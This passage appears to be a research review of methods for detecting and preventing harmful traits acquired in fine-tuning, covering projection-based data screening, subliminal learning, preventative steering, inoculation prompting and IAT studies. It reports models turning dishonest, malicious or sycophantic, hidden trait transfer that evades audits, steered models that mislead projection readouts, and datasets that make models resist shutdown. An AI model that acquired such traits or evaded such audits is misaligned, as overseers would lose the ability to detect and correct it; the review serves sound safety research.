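projection difference = (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) · v,

where a is the average activation over the tokens of the response. A dataset's score is the average over its examples. Here are three invented examples, projected onto a direction for sycophancy.

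| Prompt | Training response | Model's own response | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell me you love my poem | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Is my business plan ready for investors? | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| How many metres are in a mile? | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The poem has the highest raw projection, but its prompt is a request for flattery, and the model's own response is already nearly as flattering. The business plan has the largest difference between the projections of the training response and the model's own response, because the training response praises a plan the model would have criticised.

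The developer can set a cut-off by measuring how much two of the model's own responses to the same prompt differ. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, a cut-off of two standard deviations is 1.4, which flags only the business plan. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of harmless examples would also exceed the cut-off by chance.

There is a mathematical reason for the subtraction. Fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradient of log p(y), the direction that makes the training response more probable. If the training responses were random samples from the model itself, these moves would cancel out on average:

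Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. So at the start of training, a model learns nothing on average from responses like its own, however flattering they are. Only the excess can move it. But the projection difference measures that excess in the activations the model computes while reading, and these don't determine how the weights will change.

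### Whole datasets

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between the fine-tuning shift and the trait the model later expressed. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues tested both kinds of measurement on new data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules, with five datasets per subject that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. In maths, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst.

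After training, each model answered 50 neutral questions, and the researchers projected the answers onto eight trait directions. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism shifted the most, and they shifted further when the training answers were more wrong. The researchers also trained control models on correct answers.

They then tried to detect the same traits before training, by projecting the 20 datasets through Qwen2.5-7B without subtracting the model's own responses. This worked well within each subject, where the dishonesty projection had a median rank correlation of 0.80 with how wrong the answers were. Across all 20 datasets, however, its correlation with misalignment after training was only 0.05. The correlation was 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for Machiavellianism, but a developer wouldn't have known in advance which of the eight traits to trust.

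Baseline projections differed by subject, so no single cut-off could separate safe datasets from dangerous ones. Even the most absurd sports answers, for example, had below-average dishonesty projections. Subtracting the projections of the model's own responses to the same questions would probably remove much of this difference, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test that.

In a second experiment, the researchers took 12 facts that the model knew, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and had it write two datasets asserting the opposite of each. For one, they told the model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the false claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The dataset written under the instruction to answer incorrectly caused more misalignment than the other for all 12 facts on one set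 of test questions, and for 11 of the 12 on another.

For seven of the facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected both false datasets and subtracted the projection of a matching dataset that stated the truth, which is roughly what the model would have written by itself. Both false datasets scored higher than the true one on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The projections therefore distinguished false data from true data, but they were a poor guide to which false version would do more damage. Only sycophancy was clearly higher in the more damaging version for every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers caution that this may reflect the compliant tone of the instruction rather than the later misalignment.

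Within each subject, the probability that the original model assigned to the training answers was a better predictor of misalignment. The less probable these answers were compared with the correct ones, the more misaligned the model became (correlations above 0.8 in absolute value on one set of test questions). Each correlation rests on only a handful of datasets, but the measure takes little compute and needs no trait direction. It wouldn't obviously help with the two versions of a fact, since both assert the same false claim. The models trained on them differed in how strongly they still represented the truth, but a developer can only measure that after training, which is too late to flag the data.

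### Single examples

Lambert describes the projection difference as a way to flag individual examples, including ones that ordinary content filters miss. No published follow-up appears to have repeated that test, and a method that works on whole datasets may not work on single examples. Suppose every example in a dataset of 1,000 has a small bias of 0.1, with the same noise of 0.7 as before. The dataset's average has a standard error of 0.02, so the bias is easy to detect. But the share of examples above the cut-off of 1.4 rises only from 2.3% to 3.2%, so nearly all of the biased examples go unflagged.

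Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) study a different score in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, but their design would suit this problem. They rank the examples by score, split them into ten equal groups and fine-tune a separate model on each group. If the score works, the trait should weaken steadily from the model trained on the top group to the one trained on the bottom group.

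### Reading the data or testing the model

A developer could have a language model read the data instead of using activations. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared Llama Guard, a safety classifier, with GPT-4o as a judge of harm. The table shows the share of examples each flagged.

| Training data | Llama Guard | GPT-4o judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
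| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| False facts (highest of any dataset) | 2.25% | 1.25% |

The judge detects openly harmful data very well, so a developer who expects only that kind has little need for projections. Llama Guard seems to respond partly to the subject, since it flagged nearly half of the prudent financial advice. Neither tool could have flagged the false facts, but the projections at least detected something unusual in them. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the researchers had the judge assess harm, not honesty.

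A judge can also try to predict what training on the data will do. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to read ordinary-looking datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, but its advantage over guessing is smaller than that score suggests. It often answered that a dataset would make models resist being shut down, and always giving that answer would have scored 67%. These datasets would be a good test for the projection difference, which Ye and colleagues didn't try.

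Giving a model a questionnaire before and after training detects a shift only once it has happened. A developer could get an earlier warning by fine-tuning a copy on a small sample of the data and giving the questionnaire to the copy. However, the copy's answers might not reflect the change, as happened with some of Weckauff and colleagues' models.

Influence-based attribution works backwards from a behaviour to the examples responsible for it. It compares the gradient from a training example with the gradient from the behaviour:

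influence = g(example) · H⁻¹ · g(behaviour)

The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for a large model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Unlike a projection, this score estimates an effect on the weights, but it takes more compute and the developer needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. Weckbecker and colleagues calculated the gradients in a model that already had the trait, so their version is better for tracing a problem than for preventing it.

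### Traits with no visible sign in the data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one example, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers. The researchers discard anything that refers to owls, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. The student starts to name owls as its favourite animal, even though a judge reading the numbers would find no sign of this preference.

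On the available evidence, projection doesn't catch this either. Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026) compared average activations on 512 number lists from each biased teacher with those on 512 lists from the unmodified model, using the same kinds of prompt. This is very close to a projection difference for a whole dataset. The difference in activations had no visible relationship to the direction for the teacher's favourite animal, and steering with that difference produced no coherent preference. They tested only two fairly small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and studied preferences for animals rather than character traits.

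The failure makes sense if the signal lies in small changes to which numbers the teacher picks. When the original model reads "087", its activations mostly represent a number. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the actual token, so it is affected when a number comes up slightly more often than the model would have predicted. Hadley and Gultepe found the animal direction in the average gradients, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama, but only when they had created the teacher by steering. When the teacher had a system prompt about loving the animal, the gradients were not informative. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they would probably have missed the signal without knowing the right directions beforehand.

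The fine-tuning shift does better, although it is measured after training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how the teacher's system prompt moves the original model's activations, and found that the student's activations moved in a similar direction during training. Undoing the student's shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the new preference. Traits that steering couldn't produce mostly failed to transfer (rank correlation 0.75 across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B).

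Hadley and Gultepe found hardly any such match in students of prompted teachers. The two studies used different models and built their directions differently. Hadley and Gultepe used prompts such as "Tell me about cats". Blank and colleagues used the teacher's own system prompt, so their direction also includes that prompt's other effects on the model. An auditor who doesn't know how the teacher was biased would have to use prompts like Hadley and Gultepe's and could miss the shift.

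Attribution gives mixed results. Weckbecker and colleagues used it to trace a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, and the highest-ranked 30% of examples were enough to produce the full effect. It separated the examples much less clearly for a preference for elephants, and ranking whole examples hardly worked in OLMo-3-7B. Scoring single tokens was more reliable. They suggest that the signal is in a few tokens spread over many examples, which would also make it hard to detect with any score that averages over a response.

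It isn't clear how much subliminal learning matters in practice. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the effect appears brittle. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with such low-rank methods. LoRA is popular, so this isn't very reassuring. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds the effect in eight new tasks and reports a defence that identifies and prevents it without harming performance.

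The most worrying result for character audits comes from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), in which Madl trained students on a sycophantic teacher's outputs but excluded the tokens that signal agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and four different audits failed to detect it. The data still contained situations that invite sycophancy, so it was more closely related to the trait than a list of numbers would be. Even so, Madl found no validated way to screen for any naturally occurring form of hidden transfer before training.

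### False alarms, cost and what a filter removes

Stories about villains can cause false alarms, as they did in Vetter and colleagues' experiments with web documents. Vetter and colleagues point out that all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment came from language models, and suggest that the format or phrasing of a response matters as well as its subject.

Subtracting the model's own response should prevent some of these false alarms. If the prompt asks for a villain's speech, the model's own version will be villainous too, so the difference will be small. This won't work if the model refuses to write the speech, because the difference between any villain's speech and a polite refusal will be large. A raw web document has no prompt, so the developer would have to use its opening lines as one.

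However, exempting all fiction would be a mistake. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and found that extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effects weakened after later training but didn't disappear. Initial training uses far more text than fine-tuning, so a few stories in a fine-tuning set may have much less effect.

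Generating the model's own responses also takes the most computing time. For 100,000 examples with 300-token responses, the model has to write about 30 million tokens. A training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as reading or writing, so writing one response and reading the one in the training data takes about two thirds of the arithmetic of one pass of fine-tuning. Writing is slower than reading because the model produces one token at a time.

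A random sample of a few hundred examples is enough to score a whole dataset. To screen every example with less computation, the developer could generate responses to a few hundred prompts and fit a line that predicts the responses' projections from the reading at the last prompt token, which Lambert describes for monitoring. The developer could then use the line to predict the projections for the remaining prompts. This would add some error to each score.

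Filtering also removes useful data. Suppose 200 of 10,000 examples are sycophantic and the filter catches 180 of them. At the earlier false alarm rate of 2.3%, it also removes about 225 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. The losses won't be random. A sycophancy filter would tend to remove warm feedback to beginners. A dishonesty filter might remove true corrections, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that the model can't distinguish a falsehood from a new fact that contradicts its knowledge.

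A developer has alternatives to deleting a flagged example. One is to keep the prompt and replace the response with one the model wrote itself. By the earlier calculation, training on such a response has no effect on average at the start of training. Weckbecker and colleagues' token-level filter keeps the whole example but excludes the suspicious tokens from training. Preventative steering keeps all the data and changes the model's activations during training.

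## Fine-tuning experiments: preventative steering

In preventative steering, a developer who wants a less malicious model adds a malice direction during fine-tuning. Counterintuitively, the finished model is usually less malicious than one trained on the same data without steering.

### Why adding a trait can reduce it

Suppose a single number w describes how much of a trait the model's weights supply, and it starts at 0. The training responses show the trait at level 3. Steering supplies a fixed amount s, and training reduces the squared error

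(w + s − 3)².

Each step moves w in proportion to 3 − w − s, and training stops when this reaches 0. Without steering, the weights have to supply the whole trait, so w ends at 3. If steering supplies 2, training stops at w = 1, and the model shows the trait at level 1 after the developer removes the steering. If steering supplies 4, more than the 3 needed to fit the data, training pushes w down to −1, and the model without steering shows less of the trait than it did before training.

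In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious responses and measured which way training would push the activations at layer 20. Without steering, the push had an average cosine of 0.012 with the evil direction, so training was increasing the trait. Adding twice the raw difference between the average malicious and ordinary activations changed the cosine to −0.021. After training, a judge model rated the steered model's responses 33 out of 100 for evil and the unsteered model's 92. Steering with a random vector of the same length preserved 98% of the trait, so disturbing the model isn't enough to produce the benefit.

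The one-number example is too simple in several ways. It implies that steering helps by reducing the starting error, since supplying 2 lowers that error from 9 to 1. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, steering lowered the model's prediction error on the malicious data only at strengths up to 1, and raised it at 2. Yet the evil rating after training kept falling as the strength increased, from 63 at strength 1 to 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9.

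A real model can also learn a trait without moving along the direction the developer chose. When Grant and colleagues removed that direction from the training push at every layer, with no steering, the model became just as evil (89.6, compared with 90.0). This can mislead an auditor who uses the direction as a readout. After preventative steering, the model's activations projected 7.0 units lower on the evil direction than the original model's, while ordinary fine-tuning raised the projection by 5.7. The steered model would therefore look less malicious than the original, even though 30% of its responses scored 50 or more for evil.

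The example involves only one trait, but models usually learn useful things from their training data as well. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious responses in capital letters to see whether steering would also stop the model from learning this harmless habit. Without steering, the model wrote 99% of its text in capitals; with steering, it wrote 51%. Stronger steering nearly eliminated the malice but also blocked the capitals.

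### Subtracting the direction afterwards

A developer could instead fine-tune normally and subtract the direction whenever the model generates text. In the one-number example, this works equally well, because 3 − 2 is also 1. Any advantage of preventative steering must come from its effect on the model's other abilities, which the example leaves out.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. The model has little basis for distinguishing a new fact from an invented one, so learning many new facts could make it more likely to make things up. Each fact appeared in 20 differently worded conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%, but also increased hallucination. Chen and Arditi then found the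 strength at which each method returned hallucination to its original level.

| Method | Strength needed | Accuracy on new facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | – | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Subtraction while the model writes | 2.0 | 37% |

This is a fair comparison because both methods reduce hallucination by the same amount. Preventative steering is clearly better, although the model still ended up with about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts. It also preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while subtraction substantially reduced it. One likely reason is that subtraction pushes the model's activations to values they never had during training. Preventative steering happens only during training, so the finished model runs without any push.

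A developer who can't tell which data need preventative steering might want to use it during all fine-tuning. Chen and Arditi tried this with good medical answers and with answers the model had written itself. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, as the example would predict for data that don't show the trait. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model kept its general knowledge, but MMLU would not detect a change in how the model responds to dangerous requests.

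### Effects on refusal

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for such changes. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the direction for that trait at one layer. They tried 13 steering strengths from 0 to 3 and tested each fine-tuned model on harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. HarmBench's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

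| Trait | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait expression, strength 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
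| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success had happened by strength 1.25, when all three models still showed the trait more than 96% of the time. The effect didn't always grow with strength, since Llama's rate fell to 14.5% at strength 2.25 and then rose again. MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, so checking only those two measures would not have revealed the change in refusal.

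The safety improvement varied by benchmark. Scores on StrongREJECT and HarmBench both fell, approaching zero in the two Qwen models. But the smaller Qwen model still complied with about 25% to 30% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and the larger one with 37% to 43%.

For sycophancy, the results differ even in direction. In Llama, HarmBench attack success rose while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the smaller Qwen model, HarmBench and StrongREJECT improved while XSTest got slightly worse. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench ended where it began, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

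Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. This matters most for the small changes. The precise HarmBench percentages all match counts out of 159 prompts, so Llama's rise would be from 13 successful attacks to 19, which could easily be chance. The drops for hallucination are much too large to be chance, and they occurred in all three models. The layers for the 14-billion-parameter model were also a guess, scaled up from the smaller Qwen model.

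The high starting rates make the drops harder to interpret. Fine-tuning raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%, and attack success was much higher after training on hallucination data than on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data damaged refusal and that steering mostly counteracted this damage. They ran the safety benchmarks only on fine-tuned models, so it isn't clear whether the steered models refuse more or less than the originals. Subtraction kept both traits below 6%, but they applied it to the original models, so its better trait scores don't show that it would have worked better after fine-tuning.

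Overlap between the trait directions and refusal could also explain the results. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered models responding to harmful requests. Vectors that pointed away from a model's refusal direction generally made attacks more successful, and removing the component along that direction reduced the effect. Preventative steering could have the opposite effect. If the hallucination vector points away from refusal, the model may learn to refuse more during fine-tuning to compensate, and this extra refusal would remain after the vector is removed.

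This explanation fits hallucination better than sycophancy. Li and colleagues' sycophancy vectors also pointed away from refusal, but Tang and colleagues' sycophancy runs didn't consistently make models safer. The two studies built their vectors differently, so the vectors' overlap with refusal may differ too. This would be easy to check by computing the cosine between each trait direction and the refusal direction in the audited models.

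### Supplying the trait with a prompt

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea without steering the activations. The developer adds to each training prompt an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two concurrent papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the method (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model almost never used Spanish but often still wrote in capitals.

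They also added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and the broad misalignment mostly disappeared. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, where a strong inoculation prompt lowered misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in production reinforcement learning. Inoculation has better evidence of working in practice, because the preventative steering results all come from fine-tuning open models on ready-made responses.

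Preventative steering and inoculation have different effects on a model, although Wichers and colleagues describe preventative steering as a variant of inoculation. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods at strengths that reduced harmless learning by about the same amount.

| Measure | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evil rating after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
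| Prediction error on the malicious data, before training | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Change in projection on the evil direction | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

The judge rates the two defended models about equally evil, but their readouts lie on opposite sides of the original model's. To an auditor who compared them by projection alone, the steered model would look much better. Preventative steering does work better than inoculation when the model already has the trait. In a model that was already strongly evil, steering lowered the rating by 61 points compared with further undefended training, while inoculation lowered it by less than one point.

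Grant and colleagues alternated between three inoculation prompts, which made inoculation weaker than usual. Sycophancy after training averaged 41 with the three prompts, compared with 6 with a single fixed prompt. Neither preventative steering nor inoculation is always better. Inoculation did better on evil in Llama-3.1-8B (1, compared with 56 for preventative steering) and on hallucination in Qwen3-4B (56, compared with 98.5).

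Inoculation is unreliable when a prompt can't make the model show the trait. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases: hate speech that the model refuses to write, a cipher it doesn't know, and sycophancy in a base model that follows instructions poorly. Preventative steering worked well in two of these cases, and their own method worked in all three. Their method trains a small removable set of weights that makes the model show the trait, attaches it during fine-tuning, and then discards it. Across nine setups, however, the confidence intervals were too wide to determine how much better this method is.

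An inoculated model may also keep the trait and show it only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) found that GPT-4.1 inoculated against misalignment from insecure code could still give misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that desired traits can also become tied to the training context.

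Activations could help auditors find these contexts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted how much of the behaviour returned better than similarity between the texts did. The evidence is correlational and comes only from Qwen2.5 models.

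Preventative steering may leave less of this hidden behaviour. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues (2026) put the inoculation prompt back during testing, and the steered models usually showed less of the trait than the inoculated ones. But their two misalignment tests used only eight questions, and the undefended models gave misaligned answers just 1.4% and 2.6% of the time, which a commenter on the post objected would make a difference very hard to detect. Grant and colleagues also found that behaviour depended somewhat on context with both methods. Most of the remaining evil disappeared when they changed the system prompt from the one used in training, so an auditor who tests only under a new prompt could miss it.

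### Using steering to teach a trait

Developers can also use a trait direction to instil a behaviour permanently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better responses. For each question, the model writes several responses at different steering strengths, such as −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Each response earns a reward for being correct, plus a bonus proportional to its steering strength:

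reward = correctness + α × steering strength.

Training then makes the highly rewarded responses more likely in the model without steering. In preventative steering, the vector is active when the training error is calculated, so the weights don't have to learn to produce the trait. VSPO uses the vector to help generate the responses but updates the model without it, so the weights have to learn to reproduce the vector's effect.

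Zhang and colleagues report better control over four behaviours, including verbosity and resistance to misleading context, without loss of accuracy. The bonus depends on the steering strength, not the response's content, so training would also reward any unrelated style that the direction contains.

### What a questionnaire could add

These studies measured traits mainly with judge ratings, and none gave a questionnaire to a preventatively steered model. A questionnaire would be useful because it doesn't depend on the direction used in training, and a broad one could also reveal changes in traits that nobody had targeted. A questionnaire would be a poor test of refusal, which developers can measure directly by giving the model harmful requests.

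Good questionnaire scores could still be misleading. In Kocielnik and colleagues' risk-taking experiments, directions built from descriptions of people changed how models described themselves but not what they chose. If preventative steering only stops a model from learning what the steering direction already produces, a model trained with one of these directions might learn to take risks without learning to describe itself as a risk-taker.

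To test whether preventative steering affects a model's behavior as well as its self-description, researchers could fine-tune one model on risky choices with and without steering, then give both versions a risk questionnaire and new games in separate conversations. If steering lowered the questionnaire scores but not the risks taken in the games, it would have protected only the self-description. Researchers should also give the original model the same tests, to tell whether steering prevented an increase in risk-taking or pushed it below its starting level.

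## Human studies of implicit and explicit attitudes

Psychologists have long had a similar problem. People's answers to questions about race or gender may reflect how they want to appear, so researchers also use indirect measures, which infer an attitude from how someone performs a task. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, count more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles on research using the IAT, but psychologists still disagree about what it measures.

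### How the test works

In the original version for racial attitudes, names and words appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts each one as fast as possible by pressing a left or right key:

1. Press left for Black names, such as Latonya, and right for White names, such as Heather.
2. Press left for pleasant words, such as "lucky", and right for unpleasant words, such as "poison".
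3. Do both tasks together, pressing left for Black names and pleasant words, and right for White names and unpleasant words.
4. Sort only the names again, with the keys swapped.
5. Do both tasks together again, now pressing left for White names and pleasant words, and right for Black names and unpleasant words.

Someone who associates White names more strongly with pleasant things should find step 5 easier than step 3 and respond faster in it. Other participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order, because the order can affect the result.

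The D score is the difference between the average response times in the two combined tasks, divided by the standard deviation of all the response times in both. Here are two invented participants with three responses per task, in milliseconds. (The full scoring rules also deal with errors and very slow responses.)

| | White + pleasant | Black + pleasant | Difference | Standard deviation | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
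| Fast participant | 500, 700, 900 | 600, 800, 1,000 | 100 | 187 | 0.53 |
| Slow participant | 1,000, 1,400, 1,800 | 1,200, 1,600, 2,000 | 200 | 374 | 0.53 |

A participant who takes twice as long as another on every trial has twice the raw difference in response times but the same D score. In *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, Cai, Sriram and colleagues reanalysed data in which raw differences correlated with general response speed, and found that using D eliminated this confound.

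*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) compared several scoring formulas on large internet data sets, after which D replaced the original scoring. One criterion was how well each formula's scores correlated with self-reports. Some of the agreement between the test and self-reports therefore comes from the choice of formula, just as choosing a layer by its results can inflate a readout's apparent accuracy.

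A D score of zero is supposed to mean no preference, but this is disputed. According to Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, critics argued in 2015 that the neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher, and that the test therefore overestimates the share of people with a pro-White preference by about 30%. Defenders replied with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people. It tested a theory about how a person's associations fit together, which predicts that a certain regression line will pass through zero only if the tests' zero points are right. The line missed zero by 0.005 units of D, which is good evidence that the zero points are right if the theory is correct. Trait readouts have no comparable theory, so an auditor has even less reason to treat a projection of zero as neutral.

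### The original experiments

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the test to measure attitudes that influence people's judgments without their awareness. They also hoped it would work on people who preferred not to express their attitudes. They ran three experiments on increasingly sensitive topics and gave participants two questionnaires as well as the test. The table shows the average preference measured by each method, in standard deviations.

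| Comparison | Questionnaires | IAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects; musical instruments and weapons | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| Korean and Japanese names | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Black and White names | 0.30 | 1.13 |

Preferences shrank much more on the questionnaires than on the test, as they would if people adjusted their answers on sensitive subjects. In the last experiment, 19 of the 26 White students reported no racial preference or a preference for Black people on one of the questionnaires, but 18 of those 19 showed a pro-White preference on the test.

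Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz considered another explanation, that the White students were more familiar with the White names. They pointed out that the insect and weapon words were more common in English than the flower and instrument words, so familiarity couldn't explain the results of the first experiment. It could still have contributed to those of the third.

On average, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.60 with each other but at only 0.25 with the test. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz interpreted this as evidence that the test measures something different from a stated attitude. However, a test that didn't measure anything well would also correlate poorly with questionnaires. An auditor could make the same mistake with a readout. If agreement with a questionnaire validates the readout, and disagreement means the readout found something the questionnaire missed, no result can count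 against the readout.

### Reliability, self-reports and behaviour

People who take the test twice often get quite different scores. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues report an average retest correlation of 0.50 over 58 studies, so only about half of the variation in scores is stable from one occasion to another. They say that this is good enough for comparing groups, but that a single test can't accurately diagnose an individual. Averaging helps a lot. In one study, the average of eight tests over two years had a reliability of 0.89, which is what the standard formula for averaging predicts:

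8 × 0.50 / (1 + 7 × 0.50) = 0.89.

How closely the test agrees with self-reports depends heavily on the topic. The usual source for the claim that the correlations tend to be low is a 2005 meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues, which *The Gender Violence - Implicit Association Test* cites for this. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) gives a range from 0.07, for attitudes towards approaching and avoiding, to 0.70, for attitudes towards Democrats and Republicans. With a reliability of 0.50, the test's expected correlation with even a perfect questionnaire would be at most about 0.71. The correlation for political parties is therefore about as high as it could be, but noise in the test can't explain the lowest correlations.

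The evidence on behaviour is more contentious. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 184 studies led by Greenwald, the IAT predicted behaviour between Black and White people significantly better than self-reports did, according to a University of Washington press release. Forscher and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues as evidence against this advantage. More recently, *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* reports an average correlation of 0.079 between the IAT and 250 outcomes, which is about 0.6% of the variance. The best of the other three measures, a version of the IAT with a single target category, reached 0.098. Correcting 0.079 for the IAT's unreliability would raise it only to about 0.11.

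Forscher and colleagues examined whether changing people's scores also changes their behaviour. They combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants in total, of procedures ranging from brief reminders of a concept to programmes lasting several weeks. Many procedures changed the scores, though usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Changes in behaviour were generally trivial, and the changes in scores did not explain them.

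This is a serious problem for efforts to reduce discrimination by changing implicit attitudes, but it doesn't prove that these attitudes have no effect on behaviour. Most of the studies used a single short session, which may be too little to change a habit. A procedure can also change performance on the test without changing the underlying association, as happens when researchers tell people to fake their responses. Because the scores are noisy, a real link between changes in scores and changes in behaviour would also be hard to detect.

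### Four explanations

On one view, people have two attitudes to the same thing, an automatic one and a deliberate one. This would explain how a student could sincerely report no racial preference and still show one on the test. If the automatic attitude is separate, different indirect measures of it should agree with each other better than they agree with self-reports. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack uses other researchers' data to argue that they don't. The other indirect measure in those data is evaluative priming, which times how fast people judge a word as good or bad just after seeing another word.

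| Subject | IAT and self-report | IAT and evaluative priming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Political orientation | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The IAT agrees better with self-reports than with evaluative priming on all three subjects. This may just be because evaluative priming is a very noisy measure, but the table provides no evidence of a separate implicit attitude.

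In Russell Fazio's MODE model, people have a single attitude toward a subject and adjust how they express it when they have both a motive and an opportunity to do so. A speeded test gives them little opportunity. This explains why self-reports and the test agree well on politics and less well on race. According to Forscher and colleagues, the sensitivity of the subject is one of four factors that together account for half of the variation in agreement. Another is how much people have thought about the subject. People have little reason to hide their feelings about approaching and avoiding, so this factor may explain why the correlation there is only 0.07.

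Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg argued in 2017 that implicit bias is a property of situations more than of people. Surroundings bring associations to mind, so one person's score can change from day to day while the average for a place stays much the same. In one experiment that Forscher and colleagues describe, the presence of a Black experimenter changed people's implicit scores but not their questionnaire answers. But Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues report that retests after the longest intervals agree with the first test about as well as retests within two days. They take this as evidence that the test measures something stable about a person. The result could also mean that most people's surroundings don't change much.

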